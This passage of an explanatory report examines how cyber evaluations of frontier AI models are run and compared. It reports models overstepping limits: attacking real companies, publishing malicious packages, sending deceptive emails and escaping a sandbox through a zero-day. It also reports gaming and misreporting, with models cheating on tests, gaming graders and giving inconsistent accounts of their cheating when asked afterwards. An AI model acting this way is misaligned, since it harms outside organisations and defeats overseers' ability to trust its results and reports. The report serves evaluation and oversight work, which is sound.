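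With NSFOCUS's system, the older GLM-5.2 scored nine points higher than Z.ai reported for the newer GLM-5.3. In NSFOCUS's own tests, where only the model changed, GLM-5.3 solved 21 more tasks than GLM-5.2, a gain of 1.4 points. Chance could explain a gain that small when each model attempts each task once. The harness therefore seems to have mattered far more than the newer model, though some of the nine-point difference could come from time limits or other settings that the two companies didn't share.

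Neither company is a neutral judge, since Z.ai was promoting a new model and NSFOCUS was testing its own product. According to noze, NSFOCUS also contributed 205 findings to Z.ai's public ledger of vulnerabilities, so the two have worked together. CyberGym's hidden check on each submitted input makes it hard to inflate the number of solved tasks directly, but it can't correct for the tasks being public. This matters for GLM-5.3, which sometimes reproduces code from memory.

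The higher score is probably a better estimate of what a well-organised company could achieve with GLM-5.3, while the lower one may be closer to what a less specialised user would get. Neither score would fairly rank GLM-5.3 against Mythos 5 unless someone tested Mythos 5 in the same way.

### What evaluators do about it

Evaluators can make a comparison fairer by giving every model the same harness and budget. For GLM-5.2 and its rivals, CAISI used a standard agent from Inspect, the UK institute's testing software. It allowed one million weighted tokens on its contest-style challenges. Each token the model wrote counted as one, and each token it read counted as a fraction of one. On ExploitBench, every model could send up to 300 messages. A difference between two models in CAISI's comparison is therefore unlikely to come from better tools.

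However, a model can score differently in two reports that use the same limits. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's 8 July report and 24% in CAISI's joint report with AISI two weeks later. Neither report explains the difference. It is small compared with the strongest models' lead, but it would matter when comparing two models with similar scores.

A common set-up can also favour whichever model suits it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. AISI did no special tuning for open-weight models and thinks that it slightly underestimated them as a result. For its June results on FrontierCyber, Irregular instead reported the success rate in whichever harness worked best. This gives a better idea of what a determined attacker could achieve. But a model tried in five harnesses has more chances to do well than one tried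 in two, so the comparison is fair only if Irregular puts similar effort into every model.

Runs that use the same number of tokens can also differ widely in cost. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run on a range costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. One Opus run therefore costs as much as about 71 runs with DeepSeek's model. Those extra runs would help on a task that DeepSeek's model sometimes solves, but would add almost nothing if it always stalls at the same step. Evaluators could publish a second comparison at equal cost, though it would become outdated whenever a developer changed its prices.

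Breaking results down by difficulty shows whether models with similar overall scores also perform similarly on easy and hard tasks. AISI found that GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels of its narrow suite, so the overall match wasn't due only to easy tasks. The evidence is weakest at the expert level, which has only eight tasks, with five attempts per model at each. These comparisons also depend on accurate difficulty ratings, and FrontierCyber's ratings didn't separate its Medium challenges from its Hard ones.

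CAISI has a method for combining tests that different models have taken, which could help when a suite changes. It comes from research on exams and treats each model as having a capability θ and each task as having a difficulty δ:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here p is the probability that the model solves the task, which is 50% when the model's capability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together from the results, then puts the capabilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher should solve it 91% of the time. The models don't need to attempt the same tasks, as long as enough tasks overlap to link their results. CAISI used this method to estimate DeepSeek V4-Pro's score on a whole contest benchmark from a subset of its challenges.

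One weakness of the formula is that it gives each model a single capability value, θ. A model with a higher θ should have a better chance than its rival on every task, from browser exploits to contest puzzles. CAISI's own results don't fit that well. Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by 57% to 41% on ExploitBench, but GPT-5.5 scored 71% to Mythos Preview's 66% on the contest-style challenges. GPT-5.5's lead on the second test is small enough to be luck, but the change in the gap between the two tests is too large to be. A combined score therefore hides real differences in what each model is good at.

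A combined score can also depend on very little evidence. In July, CAISI had to estimate Kimi K3's overall cyber capability from ExploitBench alone, and it gave the estimate a wider margin of error. The benchmark covers only exploit development, so the estimate is weak evidence about the model's other skills. Kimi K3's 32% score came entirely from partial progress, since the model didn't gain full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks.

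An evaluator that publishes a profile, with a separate result for each kind of challenge, doesn't have to decide how much each kind should count. Irregular does this when it says that GLM-5.2 has similar technical depth to Opus 4.6 but a different profile. However, each result in a profile is based on fewer challenges, so chance affects it more, and readers have to decide for themselves which results matter. A profile can also show a pattern that an average would hide. On Irregular's evasion challenges, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 53%, GPT-5.5 54%, Sol 56% and then 51%, and Astra 52%. These results come from separate reports and at least two harnesses, so the small differences mean little, but OpenAI's models improved greatly at almost everything else over the same period. Either the models have barely improved at evasion, or these challenges are poor at detecting improvement.

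## What can spoil a test or carry it outside its limits?

Two models' scores on the same challenges in the same harness are comparable only if both models earned them in the way the evaluator intended. A model can sometimes recover a flag without the skill the challenge is supposed to measure. A model that keeps looking for another way to the flag may also attack systems outside the test, and in 2026 some of the systems attacked belonged to real organisations.

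### Solution contamination and grader gaming

In 2025, CAISI searched for cheating in its old test transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did during each run. An AI tool read the transcripts, and people checked the successful cases it flagged. Hamin and Edelman, who introduced the results, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented it, and they divide it into two categories.

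In solution contamination, the model gets hold of information that gives away the answer. Cybench includes old contest challenges, and players often post solutions to these online. CAISI found that GPT-5 solved a challenge by looking up the solution or flag in three cases, and o3 did so in one. These cases made up about 0.3% of the Cybench logs. Contamination can also happen offline, as when agents found a Cybench flag in a configuration file that someone had accidentally left within their reach.

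In grader gaming, the model satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. On CVE-Bench, a model has to exploit a particular known vulnerability, and a program checks the target server for the expected effect. For some tasks, the effect is that the server stops responding. Several models, including GPT-4o, which was fairly weak by then, overloaded the server without exploiting the vulnerability, and the grader counted this as a success.

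Grader gaming produced successes in 4.8% of the logs from CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench. Because that is a share of all runs, the share of successes that were false could be much higher. If 20% of runs had been scored as successes, for example, nearly a quarter of those successes would have been false. The cases were concentrated in a few of the 15 tasks, so fixing those tasks could remove most of the false successes.

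Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. Every model in CAISI's Cybench analysis tried to guess a flag on at least one challenge, and some did so in most of their attempts, but none guessed correctly.

CAISI's *Background* argues that a result can be invalid even if the model broke no stated rule, because the evaluator's intent is what matters for measurement. Loopholes also make comparisons unfair. If only one of two equally skilled models exploits a loophole, the one that follows the spirit of the instructions scores lower.

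### Code that a model remembers

A model can also recall the answer from memory if the relevant code was in its training data. Irregular examined this in October 2026 by planting vulnerabilities in open-source code and asking GLM-5.3 to find them. Pogorelec reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs examined.

In some runs, the remembered code gave GLM-5.3 an early clue, but in others it only supported a finding the model had already made, so the model wouldn't necessarily have failed 80% of those runs without its memory. Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too.

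Restricting internet access stops a model from looking up answers during a test, but it can still recall code from training because that code is stored in its parameters. In one of its tests of GLM-5.3, Z.ai let the model reach only a few essential domains "to prevent the agent from cheating", according to noze.

If a model remembers a program's original code, it can look for a planted flaw by checking what the evaluator changed. That may not work for a real zero-day, because the flaw is already in the published code and there may be no clean version to remember. A high score on planted flaws could therefore overstate a model's ability to find new ones. FrontierCyber avoids this problem because Irregular plants no flaws in it, although a model's familiarity with the software could still help.

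In those tests, GLM-5.3 broke no rule by using its memory. Irregular then ran separate tests in which it told the model not to output code reproduced from memory. GLM-5.3 still repeatedly reproduced code word for word and used it to reach correct answers. Irregular interprets this as reward hacking, or getting a rewarded result in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

These tests are good evidence that GLM-5.3 doesn't reliably follow such a restriction. But the restriction would be a weak remedy even for a model that followed instructions better, because an evaluator can only check what the model writes. A model could use its memory of the original code without showing that code in its answer. Testing models on newly written code would be more reliable, though that code might be smaller and less realistic than a large open-source project.

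### How often models try to cheat

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as going out of scope or breaking the rules to reach the goal by a shortcut that the task shouldn't permit. This definition is narrower than CAISI's in that it excludes exploiting a loophole within the scope and rules, but broader in that it includes failed attempts.

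Each task was a capture-the-flag challenge with limits on what the model could attack and how. AISI didn't prompt any model to cheat. An AI monitor read each model's reasoning and actions and flagged any attempt to go outside those limits. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* give the rates of these attempts, based on 475 runs per model.

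| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If the runs were independent, the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is too large to plausibly be due to chance. Chance could easily explain the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Common methods of cheating included searching the internet for solutions, attacking machines other than the target and probing the evaluation software for the answer. Some models tried several methods in one run.

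AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much the monitor missed by testing it on cases of cheating that people had found. Any remaining false alarms would make the rates too high.

The monitor may also have missed more cheating attempts by some models than by others. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of the actions that AISI classed as cheating, and AISI didn't have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. The monitor had less evidence about these three models, so their true cheating rates could be further above the measured ones.

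AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. The models didn't consistently admit it, and they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Often they acknowledged the action but said the rules allowed it, which may sometimes have been an honest misunderstanding. Reading a model's reasoning was also an unreliable way to detect cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the prohibited action in 40% of cases. Some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

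More capable models didn't cheat more often in AISI's tests, but they generally did in an earlier study by researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, which CAISI cites. The tasks may explain the difference, because the earlier study used deliberately impossible ones, where a model can succeed only by cheating. On a solvable task, a more capable model is more likely to succeed without cheating. AISI's sample was also small, with five models from two developers.

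### What evaluators do about it

AISI reviews the transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in the results it reports. A model could still have cheated without anyone noticing. Reviewing transcripts also takes time, and runs are getting longer.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends using AI to find suspicious runs for people to check. CAISI started with "overzealous" AI reviewers, which flagged anything that might be cheating, and refined their instructions as people ruled out false alarms. It also combined several reviewers' judgements and gave the reviewers the intended solution, which made them much better at recognising unintended ones. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes its joint paper with AISI and other evaluators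 on these methods. AISI and Meridian Labs have built Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for this work.

Clearer rules help both the models and the reviewers. CAISI's old CVE-Bench instructions banned looking up more details about the vulnerability, but they didn't require the model to use the specified flaw. The new ones let a model download and study the target's source code, as a human researcher would, but not look up details of the flaw. They also state that causing the required effect without using that flaw counts as failure. Rules can also be too strict, since a ban on legitimate methods would make a model look less capable than it is.

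Models had used the internet legitimately in CAISI's cyber tests to install software and read documentation, so CAISI now allows software installation and access to approved domains rather than cutting off the internet completely. Its coding tests run fully offline.

Fresh challenges reduce the risk that a model has already seen the answer, which is one reason Irregular writes most of its own. CAISI encourages evaluators to share transcripts and solutions so that outsiders can look for cheating, but published solutions can end up in a later model's training data. CAISI suggests giving solutions only to people who ask, or sharing transcripts for just some of the tasks.

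Checking that a challenge can be solved also matters for containment, because a persistent model can turn to targets outside the test if the challenge is impossible. After AISI accidentally made a task unsolvable by misconfiguring it, the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. AISI reports no damage or leak, but says the attempt could have worked against less secure systems.

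Something similar happened in October 2026 during an alignment test at Trajectory Labs, another evaluation company. According to *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026), the company gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, for answers that did not exist, and impersonated its staff. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, but they twice returned to the real one. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that the agents accessed no private data.

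### How should a forbidden shortcut count?

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a challenge. It succeeds as intended in 30, takes a forbidden shortcut to the flag in 10 and fails in 60. If the evaluator accepts every flag, the success rate is 40%. Counting the shortcuts as failures lowers it to 30%, while discarding them gives 33%, or 30 of the remaining 90 attempts. CAISI suggests discarding rule-breaking runs when they are rare and automatically marking them as failures when they are common.

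Counting shortcuts as failures makes sense when the aim is to compare models on one skill, and it removes any advantage from ignoring the rules. But the evaluator doesn't learn whether the model would have solved the challenge properly if the shortcut had failed or been unavailable, so the score may understate its ability.

A shortcut can also be evidence of skill, because a real attacker wouldn't follow the evaluator's rules. Looking up a flag online requires almost no hacking ability, but breaking out of a secure test environment may require more than the challenge itself.

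An extreme case of this occurred in July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test with no outside evaluator. OpenAI was running ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, both with reduced safeguards. OpenAI (2026) reports that the models used a zero-day to escape an isolated environment and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained test solutions from its production database.

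This shortcut is solution contamination and deserves no credit as an ExploitGym result. But it is much more informative than an ordinary solve about what the models can do to real, defended systems, and it is also evidence that they will ignore the limits of a task. A single success rate can't express all three points, so evaluators should report serious shortcuts separately and describe what the model did. For minor ones, a count is probably enough.

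If shortcuts are common, evaluators who report those runs separately may have too few valid runs left to estimate a model's ability. AISI says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Real organisations attacked during Irregular's tests

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its evaluation records for similar cases. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. All six involved test environments run by Irregular. Three other developers later disclosed incidents from Irregular's tests.

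| Developer | First public disclosure | What the developer reported |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Three incidents involving three models and three organisations |
| OpenAI | 4 August | A model exploited a real website whose name matched that of the fictional target |
| Meta | Early August | A pre-release version of Muse Spark 1.1 accessed information on a website and changed its database |
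| Google | 18 September | Gemini entered the systems of three companies |

Unlike in the Hugging Face attack, the models in these incidents didn't have to break out of anything. The tests should have been isolated, but a configuration error had left internet access open. Anthropic and OpenAI had told their models they had no internet access. Realistic targets are normal in these tests, so a convincing company website wasn't strong evidence that the company was real.

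Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how each model behaved:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, in four separate runs. It obtained login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In every run, the model recognised at some point that the system was real, but it didn't stop.
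- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it was available for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used login details from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. It had reasoned early on that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.
- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped by itself once it concluded that the company was real.

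In the first and third cases, the model looked elsewhere after struggling to reach its intended target, as the models at AISI and Trajectory Labs did. Only the newest model stopped. It would be encouraging if newer models were more likely to stop, but the three models faced different situations, and Anthropic warns against concluding much from three cases.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models were pursuing their assigned goal under a false belief. That is fair for the early part of each run, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept going after it had recognised a real system. Anthropic's later assessment also described biased reasoning and reckless behaviour, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

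Google didn't regard its case as misalignment either. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Gemini stopped after it determined that the systems belonged to real companies, and that Google said they suffered no damage.

### Irregular's account

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, attributes all the public disclosures to one issue in a single scenario. The scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a company. Irregular had checked that its fictional company name wasn't in use but missed a little-known real domain. The instructions gave the addresses of the simulated target. In the vast majority of runs the models stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful they targeted the real domain.

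This fits the first of Anthropic's incidents, as well as OpenAI's. It fits Anthropic's other two less well, because Anthropic says each of the three came from a different scenario. The incidents seem to share an open internet connection, whereas the name overlap explains only some of them. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made a related objection in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, arguing that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents.

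Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. At that rate, they would have had almost no effect on the models' scores. But Irregular runs at least thousands of simulations before a typical release, so even a rate somewhat below 1 in 10,000 could lead to an attack on a real organisation every few releases.

The incidents were also hard to notice. Monitoring software looks for signs of an attack, but almost every run of a hacking test contains them, so the software also has to distinguish real targets from simulated ones. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case, in which a model had reached a real system in January 2026, about six months before Anthropic's review. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July hadn't detected the intrusions either.

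Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the company hadn't configured the isolation controls for the tests, and cited time pressure. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. Finding the error took months, though Lahav said the company corrected it the same day.

Irregular has never published a total number of incidents. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early August the company wouldn't say whether the problem had affected any other clients. Later that month, Irregular said it had timed its own account to follow public comments from all relevant customers, but Google didn't confirm its incidents until 18 September. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular then acknowledged that all four developers' disclosures concerned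 the same issue and said it had told the developers in late July. Anthropic, however, says it was the one that notified Irregular, on 27 July.

Constantin argues that, because the incidents shared a cause, they show a problem with managing a supplier more than four developers losing control of their models. That is right about how the models reached the internet, but it doesn't explain why some models stopped when they recognised a real system and Opus 4.7 didn't.

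### AISI's own incident

AISI had an incident in the same period, but it had deliberately given the models internet access. In a test that began on 25 July, AISI counted 19 events in which models went beyond the test's scope. GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two, and Anthropic's models for the other 17. In the most serious episode, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented online identities, tried to get malicious code into a real software project and sent deceptive emails to its developers.

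ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* reports that these attempts failed, that AISI found no real-world harm and that no model escaped its sandbox. The three kinds of incident need different remedies:

| Incident | Did the evaluator intend to allow internet access? | Did the models break out of isolation? |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular's tests | No | No, an error had left the connection open |
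| AISI's cyber range test | Yes | No, but they used the access for actions outside the test's scope |
| OpenAI's Hugging Face incident | No | Yes |

Checking the connection before each test would probably have prevented the incidents at Irregular. It wouldn't have helped AISI, which knew the connection was open but hadn't told the agents how they were allowed to use it. AISI has since identified this omission as a possible cause. OpenAI says that AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July and that AISI contained the activity within about an hour. The models had been running for up to three days by then, so the monitoring limited the incident but didn't prevent it.

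AISI was more open than Irregular about what had happened. It named the models, counted the events, said when it detected them and committed to an independent review. Woodward said an outside reader could verify nothing in Irregular's account, which gave no dates, did not name the people responsible for the fixes and set no criteria for judging whether the fixes had worked.

### What changed afterwards

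Irregular disabled the affected scenario, expanded its manual review of runs and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also plans to repeatedly check the names in its scenarios, because someone can register a matching domain after a scenario is finished. The company promised a white paper on safe testing, but by early November it hadn't given a publication date.

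The developers made changes too. Google worked with Irregular to adjust its testing procedures. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, approves internet access and decides when to stop a run. Anthropic committed to more continuous monitoring and closer checks on its suppliers. It also suggested that a prompt stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept its models off the internet. AISI's cheating study gives some reason to doubt this, because models in the study broke explicit limits in about one run in nine.

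The attacks could raise questions under computer misuse and data protection laws because the affected organisations never agreed to take part in a test. In August, The Record couldn't establish whether any police force or regulator had opened an investigation, and neither Irregular nor its customers had said publicly whether they had notified regulators.

Much of what the public knows therefore comes from voluntary disclosures. Neely points out that no regulator required Trajectory Labs or Epoch AI to publish their accounts of the October incident. Epoch AI has proposed three minimum standards for evaluators: informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards.

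## Can outsiders repeat the results, and how independent are the evaluators?

Outsiders can check a published score by rerunning the same challenges, testing the same claim with different challenges, or auditing the transcripts. Rerunning helps show whether the score was due to luck, but it repeats any faults in the challenges. Different challenges can expose those faults, though if the two sets give conflicting results, it may be hard to tell which is wrong. Transcripts show how a model succeeded, including whether it cheated, but not how often it would succeed again.

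| Test | Who can rerun it? | Can others test the claim with new challenges? | Who can audit the transcripts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular's private suites | Irregular | Yes, if they have access to the model | Irregular and, at least in some cases, the model's developer |
| AISI's ranges | AISI and partners such as CAISI | Yes, if they have access to the model | AISI |
| Open tests such as ExploitBench | Anyone with the model and enough money | Yes, if they have access to the model | Anyone, where the researchers publish them |

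Most outsiders can check Irregular's results only by testing models on new challenges. This worked for GLM-5.2, which fell behind on long attacks in both Irregular's tests and AISI's. It works less well for an unreleased model, because the developer decides who can test it.

### Why a June result can't be compared with a September one

FrontierCyber is hard to repeat, even for Irregular, because the products it uses keep changing. Irregular therefore ties each result to a dated snapshot that fixes the challenges, software versions, starting positions, checks for success and scoring rules.

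Irregular compares models only on the same snapshot and at the same time. On the September snapshot, GPT-6 Astra scored 38% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 15%, so Astra's score was about two and a half times as high. Using Sol's June score of 10% instead would make Astra's score look nearly four times as high.

Using the June snapshot again in September wouldn't make the comparison fair. Suppose the snapshot includes a database with an unknown flaw. A model tested in June has to discover the flaw. If someone publishes the details in July, a model tested in September may have learned them in training, in which case the challenge no longer measures discovery. Testing both models on the same day doesn't completely solve this problem, because the newer one may have more recent training data.

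A challenge also can't be repeated under its original conditions once the product's maker has fixed and disclosed a zero-day found in a run. The original attack no longer works on the updated product, and the flaw in the old version is now public. Outsiders could still audit the original runs if Irregular released the transcripts after the fixes.

### AgentCyberRange, an open alternative

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai released *AgentCyberRange* in June 2026 to let more people study long attacks. They list AISI's The Last Ones among the tests that aren't open. They published their own targets, dataset and testing software, so others can run the same challenges or add new models.

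The first part of the benchmark contains 15 real web applications with 110 vulnerabilities. The researchers planted 36 of these. Another 56 were already public, and 18 were zero-days. The second part has eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. Only 43 belong to an attack route, so a model can waste much of its budget on the rest. Some networks also have antivirus software, decoy services or an AI defender that reacts to suspicious activity, whereas even AISI's Zero Energy range had no active defender.

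Six models each attempted every task three times without hints. GPT-5.5 did best, with average success rates of 16.1% on the web vulnerabilities and 31.7% on the networks. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 did worst, with 3.0% and 5.7%. Detailed hints raised GPT-5.5's rates to 33.0% and 46.3%, which suggests that finding the right target was a large part of the difficulty.

A researcher who reran the benchmark might get a similar average but a different list of vulnerabilities. GPT-5.5 found 31 of the web vulnerabilities across its three attempts, but only 17 of them more than once.

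The benchmark can't check every claim about long attacks. For example, it has no Windows domain attacks, whereas the goal in Zero Energy was to take control of a Windows domain. Its 18 zero-days will also become less useful. The researchers reported them to the software's developers before including them, but later models may learn about them from the published dataset.

### ExploitBench, a public test with a perfect score

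*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) is unusually easy to repeat. It fixes the versions of the target and all the software the target depends on, because a later update could stop an exploit from working. A program checks each milestone without relying on an AI judge. The code is public, and so are the transcripts for publicly available models. Based on the paper's average costs, three attempts at each of the 41 flaws would cost about $95 with MiniMax M2.7, the cheapest model tested, and about $25,000 with Claude Mythos Preview.

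When the paper appeared in May 2026, outsiders still couldn't check its most striking result. Mythos Preview took full control of the target for 18 flaws, while none of the eight publicly available models did so for any flaw in the same set-up. Anthropic had given the researchers access to Mythos Preview under a collaboration agreement, but the public couldn't use the model and the published transcripts didn't cover it.

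OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 100% for Astra in September, compared with 78.5% for Sol. Outsiders can download the test but would struggle to reproduce this score, because OpenAI ran the model without its production safeguards. According to Gooding, the version available at launch refused to write exploits. OpenAI also combined five attempts per flaw, while Lee and Brumley combined three, so its scores aren't directly comparable with theirs.

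Astra may have learned about the older flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 39% on it. This is good evidence that the perfect score overstates how well Astra would do on unfamiliar flaws. But the new flaws may be harder, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from memory. The scoring may also differ, since OpenAI describes the new result in terms of running arbitrary code, while the original score includes earlier milestones.

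The new version is internal to OpenAI. It deals better with contamination, but outsiders can inspect the original test and not its replacement.

### Secrecy against openness

Developers can train a model to do well on a public test, even if they never give it the answers. David Slater, co-founder of the AI security company Armadin, told Axios that the company's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and human expertise. Armadin sells AI-based security testing, so it has an interest in saying this, but Astra's two scores on ExploitBench support the same conclusion.

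US government evaluators are also building tests that models haven't seen. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISI. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said the data had to be held out because models overfit to widely distributed tests. According to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026), NIST has also started a programme that grades models on exclusive data.

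Secrecy can also prevent misuse, because some FrontierCyber transcripts contain working attacks on products that people still use.

But secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. If a private challenge has an easy shortcut, outsiders depend on the evaluator to notice and admit it. Lee and Brumley found two ways to cheat in early versions of ExploitBench and explained how they blocked them. Readers can inspect the code for other ways to cheat.

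An evaluator also has little reason to keep a challenge secret after retiring it, unless the challenge reveals an unfixed flaw. Until then, the evaluator can share the challenge privately with another institution, as AISI and CAISI did when they tested Kimi K3 on The Last Ones. The second institution can then check the result, although readers still have to trust both institutions.

### What a reader needs to know about a score

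An evaluator can keep its challenges private and still publish the test conditions. Readers need at least the seven details below to judge a score. Irregular's report on Astra gives fewer of them than the two papers on open tests do.

| Detail | Irregular on Astra | Lee and Brumley | *AgentCyberRange* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of challenges | 226 in FrontierCyber, 10 scenarios and 22 atomic challenges | 41 flaws | 110 web vulnerabilities and 8 networks |
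| Runs per challenge | Not stated | 3 | 3 |
| Budget per run | Not stated | 300 turns | 150 steps for web tasks, 500 for networks, and two hours for either |
| Harness | Not stated | The same basic software for every model, with other set-ups reported separately | Named for each model |
| Model version | Name only | Name only | Name only |
| Safeguards | Not stated | Eight models through their public interfaces, Mythos Preview by agreement | Runs that ended in refusals left out of the network results |
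| Date | Test date not stated | Paper dated 15 May 2026 | Paper released in June 2026 |

Without knowing the number of runs, readers can't tell whether Astra's 38% on FrontierCyber is its average success rate per run or the share of challenges it solved at least once in several runs. The comparison with Sol is more reliable, provided both models had the same number of runs.

Irregular's rule is to report the time of testing alongside the results. Its Astra report states that both models faced the same snapshot, but not when Irregular tested either one. Readers therefore can't confirm that the comparison fully followed the rule.

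The kind of budget matters as well as its size. Lee and Brumley limited the number of turns because a time limit penalises models that respond slowly. In *AgentCyberRange*, GLM-5.1 averaged 111 minutes on the network tasks, close to the two-hour limit, while GPT-5.5 averaged 85 minutes. Some of GLM-5.1's failures may have come from slow responses rather than a lack of skill.

Small changes to the harness can also affect results. When Lee and Brumley added reminders during the run, such as a prompt to submit partial work, GPT-5.5 built important components of an exploit for 22 flaws instead of 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures. A report that described the harness only as "a standard agent" would leave out the reminders.

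Readers also need to know how the evaluator treated refusals. *AgentCyberRange* excluded 12 network runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue. This makes sense for measuring skill but would overstate how often an ordinary user could get the model to succeed.

### Who pays Irregular, and who can keep quiet

Irregular's customers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, which develop models that it tests. Its 2025 funding announcement (Irregular, 2025) reported annual revenue in the millions. A year later, it had 50 employees and was raising money at a valuation of $1.5 billion, according to Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026). That valuation depends partly on keeping a few large customers.

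Besides testing models, Irregular improves their defensive abilities and helps train them to be safer, its co-founder Omer Nevo told Globes. If it later evaluates a model it helped train, it is partly judging its own work. The scores may still be accurate, but its reports should disclose any such role.

Commercial pressure could push a score in either direction. A developer may welcome a low score because it suggests that the model needs fewer safeguards, or a high one because it advertises the model to security companies. Irregular has published a serious warning about a customer's product, concluding that offensive use of Astra could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems". This is only weak evidence of independence, because OpenAI had itself placed the model at its highest cyber risk level.

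Selective publication would be harder to detect than a false score. Irregular doesn't appear to have published its contract terms, so outsiders don't know whether a customer can delay or block a report. They also don't know how many evaluations were never published. In August 2026, for example, Irregular wouldn't tell Martin whether the containment incidents had affected other clients.

### What government evaluators can do

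AISI and CAISI don't depend on fees from developers, so they have less financial reason to please them. But they usually need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. According to SSTI, when the US government gave CAISI its current role in 2025, it told the centre to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators. An evaluator that relies on such agreements may worry about losing access, even if nobody threatens to withdraw it.

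Governments have interests too. The US government renamed CAISI in 2026, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes it as industry's main point of contact for testing. CAISI therefore works closely with American developers while comparing their models with Chinese ones. Its findings on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 are more credible because Britain's AISI tested the same models, although Britain and the US are close allies.

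The evaluators are also not entirely independent of one another. Irregular announced in 2025 that the British government uses its SOLVE system, and AISI and Irregular co-wrote their study of token budgets. If both made the same mistaken assumption about what is difficult, they could reach the same wrong results.

The US government plans to use tests that the public can't see. President Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also created a voluntary system in which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

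The order's section on frontier models doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release, but Breaking Defense (2026) reports that developers still can't opt out of the NSA's benchmarking. The NSA could presumably test a released model without the developer's help, but it would need cooperation to test an unreleased one or to have the safeguards removed. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director wants access to "all" models but didn't name the companies taking part.

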